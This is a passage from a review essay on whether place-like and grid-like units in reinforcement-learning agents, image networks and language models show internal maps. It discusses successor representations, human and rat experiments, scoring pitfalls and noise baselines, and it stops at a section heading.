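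Place fields can appear even in a module that learns nothing. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) describes an agent with 16 chains of units. When a visual feature activates the start of a chain, the activity moves along it one unit at a time. The connections within the chains are fixed, and the agent learns only which features start them and how to act on their activity. In a maze full of identical-looking obstacles, the chain units developed place fields.

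Each unit fires before the next one in its chain, and the fields depend on the routes the agent takes, so the activity looks like that of an SR. But as Lin and colleagues point out, the module learns no predictive map. A unit late in the chain has a place field because the agent usually takes the same route after seeing a particular landmark. An analyst who saw only the fields could easily conclude that the module had learned to predict.

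The agent also shows that good navigation doesn't require place fields. Lin and colleagues replaced the chains with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with a trainable memory. Its units had no localised fields, but with rich visual input it reached the goal in 93% of episodes, compared with 86% for the chains with the sparse input that suited them best.

### How maps can mislead

An activity map can also look place-like because of how an analyst makes it. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find a hidden platform in a simulated square pool (the pools used with rats are round). The agents had layers of only 16 units. Liu and Borisyuk recorded one layer while the agents swam and scored each unit's map by how neatly its regions of high and low activity separated.

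Some units had localised maps. The map scores were higher when an agent also had to learn a side task. Among similar side tasks, reporting which quarter of the pool the agent was in raised the scores most. Agents with higher scores swam directly to the platform more often, but this behaviour was more closely associated with units that responded to the direction the agent was facing.

Liu and Borisyuk's formula for the maps adds up a unit's activity near each spot and divides by the total number of time steps. Experimenters working with rats divide by the time spent near that spot instead. Liu and Borisyuk note that their maps clearly depend on the agents' routes, and that the circular paths of some agents are visible in them. Some of the place-like patterns could therefore show where the agent went. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng avoided this problem by placing their agent at each position themselves.

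Other researchers compare the combined activity of many units. *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* reduces the activity of recurrent agents to a few components that reflect reward, strategy and time, and finds similar components in recordings from the rat hippocampus. Agents that could observe their whole environment did not match the recordings. The components come from the network's own activity, but the analyst chooses how to combine the units, so the result doesn't show that any single unit resembles a neuron.

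*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) maps the responses of single units in a recurrent network that learned to predict movements through a branching maze. Some units responded to a whole set of branches, and others to a small region, a dead end or a particular path. The paper presents these units as examples of what predictive learning can produce, not as direct counterparts of neurons.

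### Do agents use their place-like units?

The best evidence that a unit's pattern matters is that the agent performs worse when researchers disrupt the unit. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng added noise to different types of unit in agents searching for the unmarked goal. Noise in the place-like units impaired performance most, whether the researchers disrupted one unit at a time or all units of a type together.

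Lin and colleagues scrambled the output connections of 32 units at a time in the layer that reads the chains. The agent performed as well as before when these were the units whose activity carried the least information about position. When they scrambled the units that carried the most, the agent's success rate fell by only 4.9%, but its average route to the goal grew from 1,065 frames to 2,794.

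Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 20 LSTM agents on an 8 × 8 grid of objects that changed on every trial, so the agents had to learn a general way of navigating unfamiliar places. At each step an agent could choose either a direction or one of the neighbouring objects. Silencing the ten units most closely related to its choice of direction impaired performance most when only directions were available, while silencing the ten most closely related to its choice of object did so when only objects were available.

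### The missing grid cells

Lan and colleagues also looked for grid cells in these agents and found no strong evidence of any. Many theorists think grid cells help animals work out the direction to a distant goal, yet these agents did something similar. When free to choose, they moved by direction on 73% of their steps, about as often as people did on the same task.

Of the agents' units, 22.9% responded to the same region of the grid in different environments, 6.4% to landmarks, and 65.8% to a combination of the two. These categories are broad. A unit counted as spatial if its average activity differed between the four quarters of the grid, a much easier test to pass than Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's. Many of the spatial units were most active near the edges and looked more like boundary cells than place cells.

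The other studies can't say much about grid cells, because most of them weren't looking for any:

| Study | Place-like units | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayabaskaran and Cheng | Yes, if the agent moves by compass direction | No category for them |
| Fang and Stachenfeld | Yes, in the prediction module | None reported |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes with fixed chains, no with an LSTM | None reported |
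| Liu and Borisyuk | Some, but the maps may reflect the agent's routes | Score not designed to detect repeating patterns |
| Lan and colleagues | Units that prefer a region, by a loose test | No strong evidence |

The disputed grid-like units in Banino and colleagues' agent don't fill this gap. According to *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence*, they arose from learning to path-integrate along the trajectories of real rodents, not from learning about reward.

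Most of the SR's eigenvectors are not hexagonal, so finding them in an agent would take a different test from finding hexagons. The test would have to show that a unit's map consists almost entirely of a single eigenvector, or of a mixture of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. Showing that the map contains some of these patterns wouldn't be enough, because any map of a room, including a plain place field, is a weighted sum of all of them. None of these studies reports such a measurement.

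## What kind of internal model is a successor representation?

An agent with an exact successor representation (SR) has a complete record of how it tends to move from state to state. It doesn't know what each of its actions does, and when its surroundings change, parts of the record stay wrong until the agent travels the old routes again. Experimenters have used these limitations to test whether people and rats rely on an SR. Both behave more like SR learners than like the standard alternatives, but people also adapt to one kind of change that a standard SR learner should be unable to handle.

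### Recovering single steps from M

M adds up predictions over many steps, but the single steps are still in it. Since M = (I − γT)⁻¹, inverting M gives I − γT, and therefore

T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ

For the chain A→B→C with γ = 0.9, M⁻¹ has ones on the diagonal, −0.9 from A to B and from B to C, and zeros elsewhere. The formula turns this into T, which has a 1 from A to B and from B to C. M's entry of 0.81 from A to C disappears because the two single steps already account for it.

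If the agent never stops moving, it can also work out γ from M, because each row adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + ..., or 1/(1 − γ). The rows of the three-position corridor add up to 10, so γ must be 0.9.

This only works with the whole table. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single entry of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to visit the state in two steps and never again, or that it has a 90% chance of visiting on the next step and no chance later.

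### Actions and habits

The recovered T mixes the layout of the environment with the agent's habits. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write it as an average over actions:

T(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a), summed over all actions a

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action takes it to s′. M depends on these probabilities only through the average of P(s′|s, a) over actions, weighted by π(a|s).

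Suppose an agent in the corridor moves by pressing one of two buttons, and presses each half the time. In one version, the first button always moves it left and the second always moves it right. In another, both buttons move it left or right at random. T and M are the same in both versions, but the agent can choose where to go only in the first.

The eigenvectors have the same limitation. In the corridor, an average random step halves the pattern (1, 0, −1). A step left turns it into (1, 1, 0), and a step right turns it into (0, −1, −1). Neither is a multiple of the original, so the eigenvalue ½ doesn't describe the effect of either action.

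An agent that uses M to make decisions therefore needs another source of knowledge about actions. The simulated agents of Russek and colleagues use a separate record of where each action leads, and compare the values of the neighbouring states. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues instead give every combination of state and action its own row and column, which makes the full table for their maze 16 times as large. This table distinguishes the effects of the first action, but still assumes the agent will follow its usual policy afterwards.

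### Keeping only the slowest eigenvectors

A brain or a program might save memory by keeping only the slowest-varying eigenvectors of M, which describe the large-scale shape of the environment. This compressed version no longer represents single steps accurately.

Take a corridor of ten positions in which the agent wanders at random. M has ten eigenvectors. If we keep the slowest four and use them to rebuild the row of T for the fifth position, we get:

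| Next position | 3rd | 4th | 5th (staying put) | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rebuilt from four eigenvectors | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The agent never stays put in the middle of the corridor, but in the rebuilt row this is the most likely outcome. Some of the entries for more distant positions are slightly negative, so they can't be probabilities. The row preserves only the rough fact that the agent will still be near the middle after one step. In a building, the slow patterns would similarly preserve which rooms connect, but they would retain little trace of a pillar in the middle of a room.

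### A changed step

Even a full M can go out of date. The agent in the three-state chain has the right value for A as soon as a reward moves, but adjusting to a change in the transitions between states is harder.

Put the reward of 10 back at C, and suppose that B now leads to a new state, D, where there is no reward. The agent discovers this by starting at B, again and again, until its row for B is correct. It never starts at A during this time. Its table is now:

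| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has learned that B is now worthless and that A leads only to B, but it still values A at 8.1. As with the blocked chain, it must step from A to B again to correct that value.

This table isn't the SR of any possible environment. Applying the recovery formula to it gives 1, 0.9 and −0.9 as the "probabilities" of going from A to B, C and D in one step, because the rows date from different times and are inconsistent with each other.

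Russek and colleagues simulated a spatial version of this problem, based on Edward Tolman's detour experiments with rats. Their agent learned a route to a reward, and then they repeatedly placed it next to a new barrier. The agent correctly updated the row for that position, but it still headed for the barrier when it started from the original starting point.

### A habit that no longer makes sense

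M can also mislead an agent when the available moves between states haven't changed. Suppose an agent at A can go to B, which has a reward of 4, or to F. From F it can go to G, which has a reward of 1, or to H, which has none. The agent learns to go to B from A, and to G whenever it starts at F. Then a reward of 10 appears at H, and the agent finds it when it starts at H.

The best route from A now goes through F to H, which would give F a value of 9. But the agent has never gone from F to H, so that entry of M is zero. F's value is still 0.9, and the agent keeps choosing B.

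Recalculating M from an up-to-date T, as a recurrent network can do, fixes the problem of the changed step but not this one, because T reflects the same habit. An M based on random choices would help. The entries from F to G and to H would then both be 0.45, F would be worth 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 4.95, and the agent would choose it over B.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the SR to latent learning, in which an animal learns about a maze before there is any reward to find. It uses the SR's dependence on habits to study how latent learning varies with the way the animal explored.

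### Search and replay

An agent with a full model stores P(s′|s, a) and the rewards, and works out the consequences when it has to decide. In the changed chain, it would follow A to B and B to D, find no reward and value A at zero straight away. It would also find the new route through F to H. The disadvantage is the amount of computation this takes. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million ten-move sequences, although good search methods can ignore most of them.

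Carvalho and colleagues describe predictive representations as stored answers to certain queries. The successor matrix M stores how often an agent can expect to reach each state if it keeps behaving as usual, so the agent can look this up quickly. To work out what would happen if it turned left and then changed its behavior, the agent has to search.

Replay can make up for much of the difference without a search at the moment of decision. Once the agent in the chain has learned that B leads to D, it can recall an earlier step from A to B and apply the usual learning rule. This has the same effect as taking the step again, so with a learning rate of 0.1, seven replays halve the error in A's value. To correct outdated habits, the agent also has to consider better actions than the ones it took. For each remembered step, the replay algorithm of Russek and colleagues updates the predictions as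 if the agent's next action were the best one available under the current rewards. After 10,000 replayed steps, their simulated agent found the new, larger reward.

Russek and colleagues also compared this agent with one that has no SR and uses replay to update its values directly. With enough replay, both agents coped with moved rewards, new barriers and outdated habits. With too little, the SR agent could still cope with moved rewards, while the other agent failed at all three. They suggest that experimenters could look for this difference by shortening rest periods or giving people a distracting task during them.

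There is some evidence that the human brain uses pauses in this way. *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses* (2025) links replay to implicit learning of successor representations in a task with six connected states. But this link doesn't show that replay repairs outdated predictions.

### Tests in people

Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared how people respond to changed rewards and changed steps. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design. Participants first saw two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences only from the second image onward. In the reward condition, the two rewards had swapped places. In the transition condition, the third images had swapped places, along with their rewards. Finally, participants chose between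 the two starting images.

Whether the rewards or the transitions change, the right response is to switch to the other starting image. A learner that searches a full model should adapt equally well to both changes, and one that stores only values should fail to adapt to either. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, as an SR predicts. People still adapted somewhat to changed transitions, so a mixture of the SR and search seemed to explain the results best.

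Another possible explanation is that people might search a full model but learn about changed transitions more slowly than about changed rewards. Momennejad and colleagues suggested ruling this out with a third condition, in which a new reward makes a previously learned choice wrong. Because the transitions stay the same, someone searching a full model should still choose correctly, while a standard SR should fail.

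Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran all three conditions in a preregistered online study of 520 people. In the basic test, 130 light drinkers searched for cash in a virtual apartment with ten states and four routes. They made 24 trips from the start, then nine shorter trips that began halfway along and revealed a change. Finally, they made five choices from the start without feedback.

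The odds of switching to the new best route were about 1,200 times higher after a changed reward than after changed transitions. After changed transitions, participants switched no more often than in a control condition where the best route had stayed the same. But they coped with outdated habits about as well as with changed rewards, which a standard SR can't explain:

| Learner | Changed reward | Changed transitions | Outdated habit |
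|---|---|---|---|
| Stores only values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Standard SR | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| SR based on random choices | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Full model with search | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Light drinkers in the apartment | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |

Musial and colleagues think participants probably used something like an SR based on random choices, which they could have learned on the first four trips, when the experimenters made them take each route once. However, the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the data. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a searcher that learns slowly about transitions, which would produce much the same pattern, though their SR model fitted slightly better. Participants also responded faster after changed transitions (529 milliseconds on average, against 576 after changed rewards), which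 is odd if participants were searching through a new layout.

The conditions also differed in difficulty. In the reward conditions, participants had to notice one large new reward, while in the transition condition all the connections between the third and fourth stages changed at once. Nine trips may not have been enough for people to learn the new connections, whatever kind of model they had.

How much people rely on an SR also seems to depend on context. When the task took place in a virtual bar and the prizes were drinks, both light and heavy drinkers seemed to rely less on an SR and more on stored values. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (2025) reports that people mix SR and search from trial to trial and use the SR less in tasks where long-range predictions are less useful.

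### Rats and people in a changing maze

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, gave rats and people the same maze. It was a square of 10 × 10 tiles, and the experimenters could remove tiles to leave gaps. Nine rats ran on a real version two metres across, looking for chocolate milk at a fixed but unmarked tile. Eighteen people explored a virtual version for money, with fog on the floor so that they could see only the neighbouring tiles. Both species went through the same 25 layouts, with ten trials of up to 45 seconds on each.

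The researchers compared the choices of the rats and people with those of three simulated learners. One stored only the values of actions, one learned an SR, and one kept a map of the tiles and searched it for the shortest route. They moved each learner along the path a rat or person had taken and calculated how likely the learner was to make the same choice at each step. The SR learner matched the choices best in 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials.

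The SR learner fit the routes better than the searcher did, consistently across individuals but by a small margin. For people, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio was 538 over 4,500 trials, so the route on a typical trial was only about 13% more likely under the SR learner than under the searcher. For rats, it was about 11% more likely.

Changing routes are an SR learner's main weakness, but it still matched the behaviour of rats and people best in a maze where the routes kept changing. Rats and people also made mistakes there, and the searcher reached the goal more often than either species in the first five trials of a layout. The SR learner began each layout with biases from earlier ones and gradually lost them by walking around, which resembles what the animals did. People's paths were closer to the searcher's in those first five trials and closer to the SR learner's in the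 last five.

The searcher was also unusually good, because it remembered every tile it had found and always calculated the shortest route. A searcher that forgot some tiles or looked only a few steps ahead might have matched the animals better, but de Cothi and colleagues didn't test one. The SR learner had some help too, because it chose only among the neighbouring tiles that were available and so didn't have to learn from M that a tile was missing.

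Both simulated learners that stored predictions used an eligibility trace, a memory of recent steps that lets one surprise correct the predictions for several earlier states. The effect of finding a gap therefore spreads back along the path faster than under the simple rule. De Cothi and colleagues left out replay, which would have spread it further. These details matter for tests like these because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, different learning rules can eventually arrive at the same M but make different errors while learning it.

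### What the patterns reveal about the model

If a place-like pattern really is a column of M, it shows the places from which the agent has tended to reach a particular state, and how soon or how often, but not why the agent went there. An agent that lingers in a corner because it finds food there has the same column as one that keeps getting stuck there. Two agents that are still exploring at random can have the same M even if one is looking for the left end of a corridor and the other for the right.

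Grid-like patterns contain even less information than place-like ones, because the eigenvectors of a random walk depend only on which places connect, not on the agent's habits or how far ahead it predicts. Neither kind of pattern shows what a particular action would do.

Each row of the successor matrix M lists the places the agent is likely to visit, but not which choices would lead to one rather than another, so M does not contain a plan. An agent with M may still plan by searching a separate model of its actions, but a researcher would have to find that model or test for it by blocking a route.

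## What can likeness to neurons show about an artificial agent?

A unit that looks like a place cell or grid cell is weak evidence that an agent has a map, because similar patterns appear in networks that never learned to navigate, and even in filtered noise. Researchers get much stronger evidence by testing predictions about how the pattern will change in a new situation, or by disrupting the pattern and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes.

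### From a pattern to a map

The inference from likeness usually runs as follows:

1. A unit in the agent has an activity map like a grid cell's.
2. The agent therefore encodes position in the same way as a rat's entorhinal cortex.
3. A rat uses this code as a map, for example to keep track of where it is.
4. The agent therefore has such a map and uses it too.

Grid-like units are strong evidence that an agent has a map only if they are rare in agents without one. Suppose that 90% of agents with a map have grid-like units, and that a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a map. Finding grid-like units raises that probability to 95% if only 5% of agents without a map have them, but to just 53% if 80% do.

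The absence of grid-like units can be just as uninformative, because most of the networks Schaeffer and colleagues trained learned to track their position without developing such units.

The inference also assumes that neuroscientists know what a rat uses its grid cells for, and they don't all agree. Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), in *NeuroAI*, a commentary on the work of Sorscher and colleagues, ask in their subtitle whether grid cells are for path integration. *A memory model of rodent spatial navigation* proposes that place cells are memories and that grid cells encode something other than space. According to eLife's assessment, this theory accounts for many experimental results but would be better supported if experimenters found the non-spatial features it says grid cells encode. If the theory is right, an agent with perfect grid cells might resemble a rat in its memory more than in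 how it maps space.

### The case for taking likeness seriously

Sorscher and colleagues defend the comparison between trained networks and brains. They point out that mice, rats and bats have grid cells, that monkeys have a similar code for gaze position, and that human brain scans show signs of one. If so many species have the same pattern, it may be a good solution to a problem they all face. A network trained on that problem might then arrive at the same solution, even though it shares no evolutionary history with a rat.

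Cueva and Wei made an early version of this argument in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018). Their network had 100 units and received only the simulated animal's speed and heading. After training under biologically motivated constraints, its units developed several firing patterns known from the entorhinal cortex, including grid-like ones.

Different tasks also seem to produce different cell types. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* cites networks that developed grid-like activity when they learned to path-integrate and others that developed place-like activity when they learned to reconstruct sensory experience. One network that learned to predict events across time intervals developed units like time cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at particular moments.

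Another argument is that likeness helps researchers form hypotheses. They can inspect every connection in a trained network, which they can't do in a rat. Sorscher and colleagues also argue that training explores possible circuits with less bias than a theorist's imagination does.

For example, the network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* develops place-like units whose fields change from one environment to another, as a rat's do. In the model, this happens because boundary cells change their firing rates. Recordings suggest that real border cells mostly keep their rates when place cells change, which seems to contradict the model. The modellers reply that only a few boundary cells would have to change. Experimenters can look for such cells, but it would be hard to show that there are none.

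A model has more support if it fits recordings better than its rivals do. Sorscher and colleagues report that their trained networks fit neural responses significantly better than hand-designed models, and that the networks' units vary about as much as real cells. But a better fit to neural activity doesn't guarantee that a model uses the same mechanism as the brain. Networks of this kind seem to path-integrate with their band-like units, while the connections inferred from recordings look like those of the hand-designed attractor network.

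These arguments are mostly about what we can learn about brains from networks. Neuroscientists can get a good hypothesis about rats from a network that has nothing like a rat's map, so a conclusion about the network itself needs separate evidence.

### Other sources of the same pattern

Very different computations can produce the same pattern. Dordek's network does not track movement, but it produces hexagonal patterns under the same conditions as networks that track it.

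Identical grid cells could support different behaviour, depending on what they encode. Yu and colleagues compare two theories. If grid cells encode eigenvectors of the SR, they should help an animal adapt when a goal moves, but the animal's knowledge still depends on the transitions it has experienced. If they encode a general structure the brain has inferred, such as a flat, open surface, the animal can work out a direct route it has never taken. A researcher who finds grid-like units in an agent therefore can't tell from them whether the agent can take a shortcut it has never tried.

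The shape of the training room can also produce a grid pattern. Sorscher and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that Cueva and Wei's networks developed square grids in square rooms and hexagonal grids in triangular rooms. A rat's grid cells fire in a hexagonal pattern in both square and circular enclosures. A researcher who trained such a network only in a triangular room could find clear hexagonal grids and never discover that the room's shape had produced them.

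### Place-like units without training

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial units in networks not trained to navigate. They took 24 views from each of 289 positions in a square area of a virtual laboratory they had built, which gave 6,936 images. They showed these to several image-recognition networks, including two standard convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They tested two versions of each network, one trained to recognise objects and one with random connections.

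Many units met the criteria neuroscientists use to identify place cells, head direction cells or border cells, which fire near walls. Most of the units responded to some mixture of location, heading and nearness to walls. Even the untrained networks contained such units.

When the agent takes a small step, its view usually changes only a little, so a unit that adds up pixels with random weights gets nearly the same total. If the total is above the unit's threshold at one position, it will probably be above it at neighbouring positions too, giving the unit something like a firing field.

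Luo and colleagues then tried to read the agent's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall out of each network. They used linear decoders, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of the units' activity. In both trained and untrained networks, decoders fitted to 30% of the positions did far better on the rest than random guesses or a fixed guess such as the centre of the area.

To test whether the place-like units mattered, the researchers removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the decoder on the rest. Accuracy barely changed, even when they removed a large proportion, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units that the decoder had weighted most heavily reduced accuracy more, but the researchers could still decode position from the rest.

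Luo and colleagues retrained the decoder each time, so their test shows only that the remaining units carried enough information about position. Their networks never had to choose a route, so the test could not show whether losing place-like units impairs navigation. An agent that had already learned to rely on those units might still do badly without them. For example, the performance of Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's navigating agents fell most when noise disrupted their place-like units.

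eLife's assessment calls the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. The reviewers whose reports accompany *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* raised several objections:

- The study didn't look for grid cells, which are harder to explain as responses to a view.
- The walls of the virtual box looked distinctive from different angles, which may have made position unusually easy to decode.
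- Real place cells and head direction cells keep working in the dark, but a network that depends on images could not.
- Most of the spatial units also depended on which way the agent was facing. Those that didn't were a small minority, with weaker spatial tuning than real place cells.

One reviewer added that a baseline counts against a claim about the brain only if the recordings are no better than the baseline, and that the study never compared the two. Luo and colleagues reply that they are proposing only a baseline that claims about special cell types should have to beat, not a model of the brain. They plan to repeat the work with blurred images, closer to what a rodent sees, and in other rooms.

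The reviewer is right about rats, and neuroscientists also have other evidence about place cells, including experiments that manipulate them. But for a claim about an artificial agent, the untrained baseline is relevant and easy to run, because researchers can test a copy of the network with random connections in the same room.

### Filtered noise and favourable scoring

Researchers can compare grid-like units with a simpler baseline, maps of smoothed random noise (low-pass filtered noise). The units in Banino's network scored no higher than these noise maps, so their scores aren't evidence of an internal map, and the main reason for calling them grid cells is gone.

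A fixed threshold can hide this problem. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) counts a unit as a valid grid cell if its gridness exceeds 0.37. About a quarter of the units in Banino's model qualify by this standard. If the two groups calculated their scores in similar ways, many noise maps would qualify too.

A network can beat the noise baseline. Sorscher and colleagues compared the 25 most grid-like units in each network with the 25 most grid-like cells in two sets of recordings. The best units in Banino's network didn't match the recorded cells, but the best units in Sorscher's non-negative network did. Forbidding negative activity also raised the average score, so the improvement wasn't limited to a few good examples.

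Comparing the best 25 maps from each source can mislead if one source has more maps than the other. Suppose that the gridness of noise maps follows a bell curve with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The best 25 of 50 maps would average 0.14, while the best 25 of 500 would average 0.52. The larger network would look much more grid-like, although both sets contain only noise.

Flexible scoring can inflate results in the same way. *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (2026) describes a gridness score that uses the same ring of the autocorrelogram for every unit. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), each unit gets its best score from a range of ring sizes. If 5% of noise maps pass with any one ring, and a researcher tries five rings whose results are independent, 23% will pass with at least one.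 Scores from overlapping rings aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the researcher can measure it by also scoring each noise map with its best ring.

Researchers can also relax their criterion after seeing the results. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, images of digits and everyday objects were assigned positions on an abstract plane, which a network learned to report. Its units responded at scattered spots, with no hexagonal pattern. The researchers still suggested that grid cells might be a universal representation for spatial and non-spatial tasks. It is hard to see what result would have counted against grid cells if scattered spots are taken as support.

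### Patterns that a network doesn't use

A pattern can also be real but have little effect on what the network does. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) describes a navigation network in which some hidden units had stable place fields. The units with the strongest connections to the network's classification output tended to be the least selective for place. This only hints that the place-like units had little effect, because they could still have influenced the output through other units.

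Recent work on language models tests the question more directly. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned 16 common, unrelated words to positions on a hidden 4 × 4 grid. They recorded the word at each step of a random walk on the grid and gave the sequence to Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight language model. The model's training could not have taught it this arrangement, so it could learn which words were neighbours only from the sequence.

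The researchers took the model's internal activations for each word, averaged them over the last 50 words of the sequence, and plotted the averages along the first two principal components. With a long enough sequence, the 16 words formed a square grid, with neighbours next to each other, and words from a hidden ring formed a ring. When the words were the days of the week in a scrambled order, the ordinary weekly circle still filled the first two components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

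To measure the effect without relying on a picture, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i, j) |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly.

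This connects the word grid to the eigenvectors of the SR. Among patterns with an average of zero and a fixed overall size, those with the lowest energy are the slowest-varying eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian (the version that counts every connection equally). On the 4 × 4 grid, these are two half-waves, one across the columns and one down the rows, each taking the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. Plotting each word at its values in the two waves gives a square grid whose middle columns are 0.77 apart, while each outer column is 0.54 from its neighbor. The grid in Park and colleagues' plot is also wider in the middle. They attribute this to the random walk visiting the central words more often, but the shape of the waves could be enough to explain it.

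### A ring without a map

A layout like this can arise simply. If four words on a ring, A, B, C and D, start with activations that are perpendicular vectors a, b, c and d, each of length 1, then every pair of words starts √2 apart.

Now suppose the model adds the previous word's activation to the current one. In a random walk around the ring, A follows B half the time and D half the time, so its average activation becomes a + ½b + ½d. The other three change in the same way. Neighbours are now 1 apart and opposite words are still √2 apart, so the four words sit at the corners of a square. Mixing each word with the one before it produces the ring, even though the model computes nothing about the ring as a whole.

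A model doesn't need a map to predict well either, because it can copy. If "bird" has already followed "car" in the sequence, "bird" is a valid answer the next time "car" appears. Park and colleagues compared Llama with a perfect copier, which answers correctly for any word it has already seen. For a grid of 25 words, they calculated the chance that a given word has appeared in a sequence of length l as 1 − (24/25)ˡ, which is 87% after 50 words. Neither this curve nor a similar one for a copier that needs two examples can explain why Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly.

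That makes simple copying unlikely, but copying that gradually became more reliable might follow neither curve. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same task, treats its copying curves only as a guide to when copying becomes possible.

A stricter test is to have the model predict a step that has never appeared. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), researchers left some of a hidden grid's transitions out of the random walks and then inserted them in test sequences. After a long enough context, the model predicted these transitions, which copying can't explain. Yu and colleagues suggest that the SR's eigenvectors could fill in missing transitions in a similar way, by extending the regularities in the rest of the table.

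### Does the model use the layout?

In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues altered the model's activations along the components they had plotted, and its ability to predict valid neighbours changed. This suggests that the layout, or something closely tied to it, helps the model continue the walk.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the layout for anything else. They call a representation "inert" for a task if researchers can read it from the activations but it plays no causal part in the model's response. They studied four open-weight models and, like Park and colleagues, found grids and lines of words in the activations.

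In the first experiment, the models had to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when continuing a walk in their own reply, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply. The layout was about equally clear in the activations either way, so a researcher looking only at the activations would have missed the difference in performance.

In the second experiment, examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", followed the walk, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid reached about 40%, not far above the 33% that a model could get by guessing. The six examples of the two-place rule used 12 of the 16 words and the question used another, so the answer had to be one of the remaining three.

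Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so their difficulty wasn't only with learning the rule. Lepori and colleagues also tested the leading reasoning models of early 2026, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models sometimes succeeded but were not reliable.

The experiments suggest that the models used the layout to continue a walk but had trouble using it for other tasks. Whether the layout counts as a map depends partly on what gives a representation its meaning. Park and colleagues based their task on conceptual role semantics, which they associate with the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block. This theory holds that a concept's meaning comes from its role in thought. On this view, a layout that helps only with the next word has much less meaning in the model than a map has for someone who can plan a route with it.

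### A test for claimed resemblances

Researchers who want to draw conclusions from a likeness to neurons could use this procedure:

1. Before training the agent, decide how to score the patterns and what score will count as a match.
2. Score every unit and report the whole distribution, including how many units had no usable map.
3. Give the same scoring to an untrained copy of the network, and to noise filtered to the same smoothness.
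4. Compare rival models on the same recordings with the same measure.
5. Predict what a new manipulation will do to the pattern, then carry it out.
6. Disrupt the pattern and see whether behaviour changes more than it does after an equally large disruption elsewhere.

The claim that grid cells are eigenvectors of the SR is difficult to assess because the result depends on the measure chosen. Requiring hexagonal symmetry excludes most eigenvectors, while accepting any repeating pattern includes nearly all of them, along with many patterns that look nothing like a grid cell. De Cothi and Barry scored every eigenvector and found an average score below zero, while Stoewer and colleagues judged theirs by eye.

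Most of these simulations contain no network, so an untrained network is the wrong baseline for them. A better one is the table of similarities between places, which involves no prediction but has eigenvectors that are much the same waves. An untrained copy of Stoewer and colleagues' network would probably give no waves, because its outputs wouldn't favour neighbouring positions. But this comparison would show only that the network had learned which positions are neighbours, which its predictions already show.

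The SR's columns have fared better against rival models than its eigenvectors have. The columns did best in Bennett and colleagues' tests on the subiculum. For grid cells, modellers have mostly compared their own simulations with the published distortions, often using different measures, so the models are hard to rank. The fixed offsets between cells in a module favour the attractor network.

The eigenvector claim makes testable predictions. Slightly lengthening a square room breaks ties between eigenvalues, so moving one wall could turn a cell's compact central field into stripes, if the brain can separate two such similar eigenvalues. Recorded grids instead stretch when experimenters lengthen a familiar room. The irregular entorhinal cells would be a fairer test, since Stachenfeld and colleagues predicted that these cells correspond to the irregular eigenvectors.

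### Silencing one unit at a time

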